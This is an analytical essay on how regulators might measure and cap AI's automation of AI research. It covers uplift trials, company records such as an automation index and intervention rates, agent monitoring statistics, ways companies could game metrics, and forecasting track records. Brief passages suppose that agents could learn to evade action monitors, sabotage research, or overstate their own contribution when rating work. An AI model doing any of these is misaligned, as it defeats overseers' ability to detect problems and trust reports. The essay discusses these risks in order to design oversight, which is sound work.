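Another test came closer to self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and brought that model's score in a behavioural audit to 65%. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The audit covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so it does not show that the version trained on Sonnet 5's data was nearly as well aligned overall as the released one.

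These successes may not extend to alignment problems that nobody can score reliably. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on such problems could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. An experiment that relied on reviewers' impressions would then count the errors as progress.

### Trials in a rival's laboratory

Trials like METR's are not expensive by the standards of AI companies. Becker and colleagues' figures imply that their developers worked about 490 hours, which at $150 an hour comes to roughly $74,000. Inside a frontier company, the work lost by doing some tasks without AI would matter more than the money. If AI makes researchers four times as fast, a task that takes ten hours with AI takes 40 without it, so each task in the control group takes 30 extra hours. A trial therefore delays the most work, and finds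 the fewest willing participants, when uplift is high, which is also when a regulator most needs the result.

The number would also be imprecise. Converted into speeds, the interval for METR's returning developers runs from 0.9 to 1.6 times their speed without AI, so the trial could not have shown whether they exceeded a cap of 1.5 times. Even a precise result would apply only to the tasks in the trial. To use it in Amdahl's formula, the parties would still have to agree on what share of AI research those tasks make up.

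Trials are also slow. METR began its second one in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. The company would have replaced the model under test before a six-month trial ended.

Anthropic's unreleased models speed up its research, so a trial with public models would miss part of the effect. Outsiders would need the company's newest model, its private code and many hours of its researchers' time. Rivals are unlikely to give one another such access, so the trial would need an evaluator that both sides trust. The evaluator would have to choose the tasks and the participants, because a company could otherwise understate the speedup by picking work that AI does badly.

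It is harder to ensure that researchers make an honest effort. Drug trials give the control group a placebo, but Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* points out that there is no placebo for a coding assistant. Researchers would know when they were using AI, and anyone who wanted the measured speedup to be low could work more slowly with it. Screen recordings would expose some of this, but probably not a researcher who took longer to think.

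Some designs don't need a group that works without AI. METR (2026) had an AI model read 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with Claude Code and estimate how long each task would have taken without it. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times across seven people, but they again depend on a guess about work that nobody did. Evaluators could also time people once on a fixed set of tasks and then run each new model on the same set. Chan and colleagues consider this cheap once the human results exist, although it measures AI working alone rather than how much AI speeds people up. Shadow evaluations can use new questions each year, but each one takes days of an expert's time.

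A trial could also compare the newest model with the previous one. More researchers would probably agree to take part, because nobody would have to give up AI. The trial would measure how much the new model adds, but not the total uplift from AI. Estimating the total by multiplying results over several generations would also multiply their errors. The comparison would be most useful before a company uses a new model to develop its successors. A waiting period like Anthropic's would leave time for the trial, but the rule would need an exception for the researchers taking part.

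## Companies' own records of automated research

AI companies already record who works for them, what they spend and how they use their chips. A regulator could learn from these records without asking anyone to give up AI for a trial. The records also cover work with unreleased models, which outside tests usually miss. But they have no control group, so they are better evidence of how much of the work AI does than of how much AI speeds up research.

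### Fourteen possible metrics

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, some of which come from tests rather than company files. This table shows what each one can reveal:

| Metric | Extent of automation | Pace of progress | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research | Yes | Yes | |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | Yes | Yes | |
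| Staff estimates of how much AI helps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How researchers spend their time | Yes | | Yes |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Yes | | Yes |
| Actions AI may take without approval | Yes | | Yes |
| Division of compute among activities | Yes | | |
| Compute's share of research spending | Yes | | |
| Tests of whether monitoring catches an AI told to sabotage research | | | Yes |
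| Tests for misaligned behaviour | | | Yes |
| Defects in AI-produced work, by level of human review | | | Yes |
| Incidents of AI subverting real research | | | Yes |

Only five of the 14 relate to the pace of progress, and three of those require tests or trials. The other two, staff estimates and data on researchers, are indirect.

Among the metrics that rely on company records, researcher time is probably the most informative about daily work. Software would classify what is on each researcher's screen, such as writing code, designing experiments, prompting an AI or reviewing its output, and the company would report the average share of time spent on each activity. A large shift from doing research to directing AI would be strong evidence of automation. AI can do the classification at little expense, but someone has to write the software, and staff may object to being watched. The shares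 can mislead because they also change when the company changes its priorities. They don't show how hard people are concentrating, and they leave out thinking done away from the computer.

Headcount is easier to collect, since personnel departments already have it and outsiders can estimate it from LinkedIn. The count should leave out people who build products or work in sales or law. A fall in the number of researchers might suggest that AI is replacing them, but the number could also keep rising until automation is almost complete. As long as some steps need people, AI can make each researcher more valuable, which is a reason to hire more. Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking how unequal researchers' performance becomes, because a few people who use AI well might far outperform the rest. Companies could use salaries or personal compute budgets as a rough measure of performance, but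 crediting a result to one member of a team is hard.

To measure how it divides its compute, a company would sort its chip use into training, experiments, internal use of its models and customer use. Frontier companies already track most of this to control costs, so the main expense is a system that labels each job. If internal use grows faster than customer use, automation is a more likely explanation than general growth of the business. However, the ratio of internal to customer use also changes with customer demand, and a more efficient model can do the same research on fewer chips. Companies consider these figures highly sensitive, and many stopped disclosing even their pretraining compute in 2024.

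A company can calculate compute's share of its research spending (the capital share) with ordinary accounting, and tax definitions of research could make the figure comparable between companies. Suppose a company spends $3 billion a year on research compute and $1 billion on staff and everything else, so its capital share is 75%. If it spends another $1 billion on compute, the share rises to 80%, whether the money pays for agents that take over research tasks or for one larger training run. The capital share is therefore weak evidence about automation unless the company also reports how it used the compute.

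Records of AI's role in high-stakes decisions would come closest to measuring the work that people still do best. People who approve large training runs, divide compute among teams or release models would fill in a short questionnaire. It would ask whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. The questionnaire takes little effort once the company has chosen which decisions to cover. But the answers are subjective, and managers may not want to admit how much they relied on AI. Heavy reliance on AI also does not speed up research if the decisions are bad.

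### Code and staff estimates

The most widely quoted figure is the share of code that AI writes. Chan and colleagues cite a statement by Google's parent company in early 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code. Later that year, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reported 75% or more, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

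The share of code that Claude writes is a poor measure to cap because it is already near its maximum, and it can rise even if people write as much code as ever. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If an engineer used to write 100 lines a day by hand and now merges 800, and Claude writes 80% of those, the engineer still writes 160 lines, more than before. Many engineers clearly write much less than that, and one told the company they had written no code for about five months. But the percentage doesn't show how much of Claude's code replaces human work and how much would not otherwise exist.

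Anthropic also has Claude judge whether coding sessions succeed without corrections from the user. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The company warns that changes in workload can move these rates in the short term. If staff give the model harder tasks as they come to trust it, the rate will understate the model's improvement.

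Employees' estimates of their own productivity have also risen quickly. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have worked on regardless. The median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. According to The Indian Express, staff put the figure at about 12 times in October for the latest internal model, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The polls used different methods, so the figures do not form a consistent series.

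Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat lower than the poll suggested. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report, and criticised its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. Chan and colleagues point out that staff can also underestimate the gain. As people get used to AI, they expect more of it and may stop noticing its help. They may also leave out a task that AI has taken over completely, because they no longer think of it as part of their job.

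### Anthropic's automation index

The share of code covers only part of research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposed a fuller list of what AI researchers do. O*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs down into tasks, but its description of computer researchers is too vague to track automation. Epoch AI listed more than sixty narrower tasks, such as watching a training run and getting it back on course when something goes wrong. It rated each task on this scale:

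| Level | AI's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the results |
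| 4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic used this scale for the R&D Automation Index it published on 17 September 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how the company built it:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents.
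2. It arranged them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, of which 378 were at the finest level.
3. Claude studied how the company carries out these tasks and how much AI takes part.
4. A separate Claude model assigned each one a level from 0 to 5.

By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. Anthropic found no work at level 5.

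Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called this the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, and the pace of development also depends on how much time AI saves and whether the results are good. An agent could count as leading a task even if it took a week to do what used to take a person a day.

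The index depends heavily on the boundary between levels 3 and 4, since at least 64% of the work was at level 3. If the rating model had placed a tenth of that work one level too low, the correct index would be above 32%. Careful human raters could also disagree about whether a person who changed an agent's plan halfway through was directing the agent or correcting it. Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective.

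Claude helped do the work, described how it was done and rated the result. A model that overestimated its own contribution might do so consistently, and a second copy would then be unlikely to detect the error. The index could also change when Anthropic replaces the rating model with a newer one, even if the research stays the same. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic suggests other companies publish similar figures, but acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

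The task list comes from July's records, which creates another problem for comparisons over time. If Anthropic rated February on the same list, it left out any work that AI had eliminated by July and included tasks that existed only because of AI, such as reading agents' logs. A fixed list would also become outdated. Epoch AI notes that future AI systems might not need some human tasks, such as writing a memo to summarise results for colleagues, and might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research.

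### OpenAI's records of when people step in

According to Bodkin and colleagues, OpenAI reports how often agents succeed at tasks its researchers give them and how often people have to intervene, grouped by how long each task would have taken a person. It also publishes figures on its researchers' productivity, how fast they run experiments and how they use coding agents.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026, people intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The meaning of a success rate, such as the 46% that OpenAI reported for shorter tasks in October, depends heavily on how many of the successes needed help. For example, if agents complete 40% of their tasks and people step in during half of those, the agents complete only 20% unassisted. They would exceed a 30% cap on completed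 tasks if assisted successes counted, but not if only unassisted ones did.

The intervention rate is better than Anthropic's ratings in one respect, because it counts events instead of relying on a model's overall judgement. But the company still has to decide whether a brief hint counts the same as rewriting half the code. Fewer interventions might also mean that people have stopped checking. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that he barely looks at raw code any more and that his colleagues are losing the ability to take real ownership of research done by models.

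### How METR estimated the acceleration

None of these records measures how fast the models themselves are improving, so METR began its November assessment by measuring the results of the research. It used Anthropic's version of the ECI to score the company's models, including unreleased ones, and compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. Infobae reports that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR then used internal data and interviews to estimate how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

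Total acceleration can pass a limit before AI-attributable acceleration (the part caused by AI doing the research) does. If a company's research runs at 1.9 times its old pace, the increase is 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that increase, as METR estimates, it contributed about 0.7, and AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. The company's overall pace could therefore double before AI alone would have doubled it.

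In September, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, but not yet claimed a doubling, in the system card released with Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz gives this figure in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where he discusses METR's findings. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump at Mythos. A cap calculated from public models would therefore give developers a reason to keep their best models private.

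The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 matters because Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, based on the assessment and the text of the policy, that the company had probably crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said that they might already have crossed the policy's early warning threshold.

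The baselines also differ. The version of the policy that Chan and colleagues quote uses 2018 to 2024 as its baseline, which overlaps little with METR's. The same pace could therefore count as a doubling under one definition but not the other.

METR's estimate is far less certain than its two significant figures suggest. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that METR's team did not fully agree. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat quotes him promising a company report on the pace of progress and on where Anthropic stands relative to its policy.

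### Why the pace has not risen twelvefold

Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and leads a quarter of its research work, and staff feel 12 times as productive with it. Yet the company's models have been improving less than twice as fast as before.

The index and the pace fit together fairly well. Suppose the levels correspond to shares of the time research used to take. If the 26% that Claude leads now took no time at all and everything else took as long as before, research would run only about 1.35 times faster (1 / 0.74). To reach 1.9, the 64% at level 3 would also have to go about 1.5 times faster, with the remaining 10% unchanged:

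1 / (0.10 + 0.64 / 1.5 + 0) ≈ 1.9

That would be a modest gain for work where AI does large parts of each task. It is also consistent with staff telling METR that most of the benefit comes from AI assistance. The index may not measure shares of time, so this shows only that the two figures are compatible.

Timing also explains part of the gap. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February, so the work it led can have contributed little in the first months after October 2025. METR found that AI's contribution grew over the year, so the average for the whole period is probably lower than its effect in October 2026.

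The twelvefold estimate is harder to relate to overall research progress. Even if every researcher did complete individual tasks 12 times faster, the research as a whole could still have to wait for compute or for human review of code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review is now the constraint at Anthropic.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, applies the same reasoning to the eightfold rise in code. If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding used to take half of people's time, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code, because the other work would then fill all their time. An eightfold rise would require coding to have taken at least seven eighths of their time, which seems too much for a research company. More likely, the proportions changed, and engineers now write code that was not worth the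 effort before.

How much this extra code adds to research depends on how well it can replace other work. If code and other work have equal weight, and more of one can partly make up for less of the other (an elasticity of substitution of 1), eight times the code multiplies research output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The gain is smaller if the new code is less useful than the old. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusions.

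There is good evidence that some of the extra output is worth less. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so the company gained a more reliable system rather than four years of research. The MIT and Wharton analysis also suggests this, because software releases rose far less than lines of code, although most of the developers it covers do not build frontier models.

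Some of the remaining gap may come from how METR measures progress. Its index covers tasks that a computer can easily check, where models have probably improved more than in open-ended research, so the true acceleration could be lower than 1.9. A lower figure would make the staff estimates even harder to believe and would support Ramez Naam's argument that progress on benchmarks is running ahead of progress on real work. The index could also understate acceleration, because a better research tool may not affect benchmark scores until the models built with it are finished.

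Bottlenecks and low-value output together seem to explain most of the difference, and the polls probably exaggerate as well. The evidence does not show how long the bottlenecks will last. METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithms, compute or data would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted its analysis.

A cap on the automation index could still allow a large acceleration, because Chan and colleagues warn that removing the last bottleneck could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. If AI does 95% of the work in almost no time, research can run up to 20 times faster than it did without AI. At 99%, it can run up to 100 times faster, so a four-point rise in the index would increase the maximum speed fivefold.

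### What the companies record about oversight

AI could do the same share of research safely or dangerously, depending on how well people supervise it. Along with its index, Anthropic published figures on how it monitors its agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitoring system checks each action before the agent carries it out. That month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most serious, or roughly one in 2,000 of those flagged, to people.

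These figures are useful mainly for showing how little of the monitoring people do themselves. A falling number of blocked actions could mean that agents behave better, or that they have learned to avoid detection. Chan and colleagues suggest testing the monitors by telling an AI to sabotage research and counting how often the monitors catch it. They also suggest that companies record defects in AI-produced work, grouped by how carefully people had checked it. If defects rise while checking stays the same, the research needs more oversight.

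Anthropic also reported that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute in one week of July 2026, and about 12% of the compute used for research done by AI. The company calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on compute. Even so, both shares are far below the 25% of a company's total compute that AI Futures Project would eventually require.

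Bodkin and colleagues want to measure whether people still understand the research. Under Epoch AI's definition, a person can supervise and approve AI-led work without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues propose that an independent auditor pick a finished piece of work, such as a change to the training method, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. They would need to know the code's design and behaviour thoroughly, but would not have to explain the model's internals any better than the rest of the field can. If they failed, they would have to stop developing that piece of work until they had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything.

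Such an audit sets a clearer limit than a percentage does, because it has a passing grade. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a value at which any of its published metrics would restrict development. They also cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, in which one participant thought the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger of an intelligence explosion. Audits also have weaknesses. Graders can differ in strictness, and a company could progress very quickly while its staff understood every change.

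### When a high number carries a penalty

So far, companies have often had reason to advertise high figures for automation, which can attract customers, investors and recruits. A cap would give them reason to report low ones. Chan and colleagues expect that companies might understate automation if they feared government intervention.

A company could easily lower the automation index without changing the research much. It could have a person approve a plan halfway through each task, which might move the task from level 4 to level 3. If every task had the same weight, it could also merge tasks that Claude led. For example, if Claude led 26 out of 100 tasks and the company combined 12 of those into two larger ones, Claude would lead 16 out of 90, and the index would fall from 26% to about 18%. Staff could also stop discussing automated projects in the Slack channels and documents that Anthropic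 samples, but this would deprive the company of information it needs for its own safety decisions.

Financial records are harder to falsify because companies also use them for other purposes. A company that hid research compute from a regulator would have to keep its tax filings, budgets and statements to investors consistent with the false figure. But much of the evidence in Anthropic's reports can't be checked against separate records in this way. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests, a staff survey and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

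Collecting several metrics makes cheating harder. If a company reports that Claude's share of the work has stayed at 26%, while the compute its agents use has tripled and its researchers spend twice as much time reviewing AI output, an auditor would have reason to question the first figure. The company could falsify all three, but it would have to keep them consistent and involve more people in the deception. An honest company's figures would sometimes show the same mismatch, for instance if it gave its agents longer to think about each task. A mismatch is therefore better treated as a reason for an outside check than as proof of a violation.

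## Forecasts and how reliable they have been

A cap works only if it takes effect before any developer reaches the dangerous level. Testers need weeks to measure a new model, governments need longer to act on the result, and developers keep improving their systems in the meantime. Whoever sets the cap has to predict how far AI will advance during this delay and add a margin in case the prediction is wrong.

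### One year on from 16 hours

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, makes a convenient example because its growth has been roughly exponential. A horizon that starts at H₀ and doubles every T days reaches this value after t days:

H = H₀ × 2^(t / T)

In METR's data from January 2026, the doubling time T is 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR could measure reliably in May 2026.

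| Doubling time | Horizon after three months | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 33 hours | 270 hours |
| 131 days | 26 hours | 110 hours |
| 196 days | 22 hours | 58 hours |

At 40 hours a week, the fastest rate leads to nearly seven weeks of human work after a year, and the slowest to about a week and a half.

Suppose two governments want to prevent any model from exceeding a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. They expect to need six months to stop a developer once a model passes the cap, so they have to set the cap at 160 hours divided by the factor by which they expect horizons to grow in that time. They may also want to allow for systematic error, which ErnestScribbler calculated could make the true horizon 2.3 times the measured one.

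| Doubling time | Cap with six months' warning | Cap that also allows for measurement error |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 39 hours | 17 hours |
| 131 days | 61 hours | 26 hours |
| 196 days | 84 hours | 36 hours |

The choice of doubling time alone changes the cap by a factor of more than two. The best models in METR's November update can complete tasks that take a person about a week, so they would probably already exceed every cap in the last column.

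The forecasts differ much less over a shorter delay. The fastest and slowest are apart by a factor of nearly five after a year, but only about 1.5 after three months. Governments that reset a cap every quarter would therefore need to agree on much less about the future than governments that set it once a year.

### How forecasters keep score

Past data can't show which doubling time to use, because each one comes from a different period of the same record. A better test is to write down what each one predicts and compare the predictions with later results.

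Forecasters usually give a probability that something will happen. They are well calibrated if, for example, the events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

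Suppose five out of ten events happen. One forecaster gives all ten a 50% chance. Another gives five of them an 80% chance, and four of those happen. She gives the other five a 20% chance, and one of those happens. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.25 and the second scores 0.16.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains that ForecastBench, a running comparison of human and AI forecasters, converts this score to a scale on which 50% means coin-flip guessing and 100% means perfect foresight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI systems have probably matched superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. A regulator could therefore get frequent forecasts cheaply. But most questions resolved so far look only a short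 way ahead, and a regulator could hardly rely on forecasts from a model made by a company under the cap.

Judging calibration takes many resolved forecasts, and there are few about advanced AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), names this as one of the field's main weaknesses. Companies' own predictions are often too vague to score. For example, Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to restate that prediction to make it testable, and gave the restated version about a 6% chance of coming true.

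Forecasts also test the metric. An analyst who already knows the scores can change the starting year, the tasks and the shape of the curve until the fit looks good, but cannot do this with a prediction published in advance. If independent forecasters can predict a metric a year ahead, negotiators know roughly when a cap on it will start to restrict anyone and can use a smaller margin. They still need separate evidence that the metric tracks the danger, because a harmless quantity can also be easy to predict.

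### Forecasts against outcomes

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four AI questions, the experts had given the actual outcome an average chance of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to one of these outcomes, AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Their Brier score on that question is about 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1.

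These forecasters underestimated AI progress but overestimated carbon capture. They expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines did. Their mistakes on the four AI questions are also weaker evidence than four independent mistakes would be, because most of the results came from the same improvement in language models.

Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of the group's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was still no sign that it beat the algorithm. This is an argument for setting a cap by extrapolation instead of by a panel's judgement. But many of the questions concerned rare events or slow changes, which suit simple algorithms, and negotiators would still have to choose which year to start the trend from.

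The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterwards, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out in the comments that the set had only 15 problems, so the 2026 forecast was about two problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had already solved three between them.

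The panel's forecast for METR's 80% time horizon went wrong even faster. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

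The horizon would have had to double about every 216 days to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of December. That is slower than METR's average since 2019, although METR's fits are for the 50% horizon. The median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours only by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026, and even if it doubled every 196 days from there, it would reach eight hours by early February 2027.

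People who expected faster progress did better on benchmarks. At the end of 2024, 421 people took part in a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Most had a few years' experience in AI at best, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes:

| Quantity | Starting value | Forecast | Outcome |
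|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

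Some of the benchmark forecasts were easier than they look in the table, because OpenAI's o3 raised several starting values while the survey was open. It had already scored 24% on FrontierMath.

The forecasters were much less accurate about revenue and public opinion. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. Three of the ratings rose, and the median forecasts for those were 60%, 30% and 65%. This gives a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time. So negotiators could probably find people able to predict when models would reach a cap on test scores, but predicting when a given score becomes dangerous looks much harder.

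### A scenario graded by its authors

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI fully automates coding in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The group has since graded its predictions by comparing the actual pace of change with the predicted pace. A grade of 100% means events are on schedule, and 50% means they are moving half as fast as predicted.

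AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the scenario's predictions an overall grade of about 65%. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI had sped up research less than predicted, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario. Nobody had measured that starting value properly, so this part of the forecast was almost impossible to check.

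METR's 80% horizon was graded at 104% against a central run of the group's forecasting model, and at 66% against the curve the group originally published, which contained an error. If governments had based a cap on the published curve, they would have expected AI to reach the limit much sooner than the model implied.

The overall grade also depends on how the predictions are combined. The 65% grade gives each category similar weight. A simple average of the individual predictions is higher, at 75%, and their median is 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, where growth was mostly on schedule. In August 2026 AI Futures Project raised the grade to between 70% and 90%, but part of the increase may come from changes in the grading, since it had removed some old predictions and changed how it assessed the effect of AI on research.

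Overall, the scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, but it was far closer to events than a forecast that AI would barely change. Its authors deserve credit for publishing numbers that others could check. But they chose the predictions, estimated some of the outcomes and decided how to combine them, so an outside grader might reach a different result.

### Dates that move both ways

Most forecasts of when AI will match people have moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, went from about 50 years away to about five. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier in one year, to 2047. The wording of the question can shift such dates by 10 to 15 years, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

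AI Futures Project's main milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's forecasts for this milestone moved later during 2025, but its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them earlier again. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They did so partly because METR's newer data led them to shorten their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 months for Lifland.

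The AI Futures Project complains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* of substantial errors in press reports about its changes of mind. Such errors are easy to make because a forecaster's most likely year can be well before her median, the year by which she thinks the event has an even chance of happening. Anyone who compares an old most likely year with a new median will then see a delay even if her forecast hasn't changed.

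The group has also developed a simpler method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. In August 2026 Kokotajlo assumed that AI made engineers twice as fast, and that they would be 20 times as fast at the milestone. The gain above normal speed has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, this would take 21 months, until about May 2028. At 3.5 months per doubling, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, it would take 15 months, until about November 2027. The method doesn't require knowing what time horizon full automation needs, but it relies on the kind of self-reported gains that METR's trial showed to be unreliable.

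Extrapolations from time horizons, coding speed and revenue all gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is only limited evidence, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They tried to choose them without looking at the results, but acknowledge that they may have unknowingly favoured their existing views.

All these dates now assume that only technical difficulty slows AI development. A cap would make that assumption false. If AI then reached the milestone years later than forecast, nobody could tell whether the forecast had been wrong or the cap had worked.

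### What a poor record implies

These mistakes give little reason to dismiss alarm about self-improvement or to think that the danger is far away, because the forecasts erred in both directions. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred, and the best-known forecasters keep changing their dates. But AI improved faster than the tournament participants and the expert panel expected.

The record also doesn't show that the most worried people are right. In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions was not clearly related to their estimates of long-term risk. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. The forecasting mistakes are a reason to be sceptical of anyone who confidently names a single year.

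The other response is to impose limits earlier and with wider margins. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify this, because a bad forecast can make a limit too early as well as too late. The argument also needs a late limit to cost more than an early one. Suppose *q* is the chance that AI becomes dangerous before governments can act again. Let *E* be the cost of an unnecessary early limit and *L* the damage that an early limit would have prevented. Acting early is then the better choice on average if

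q > E / (E + L)

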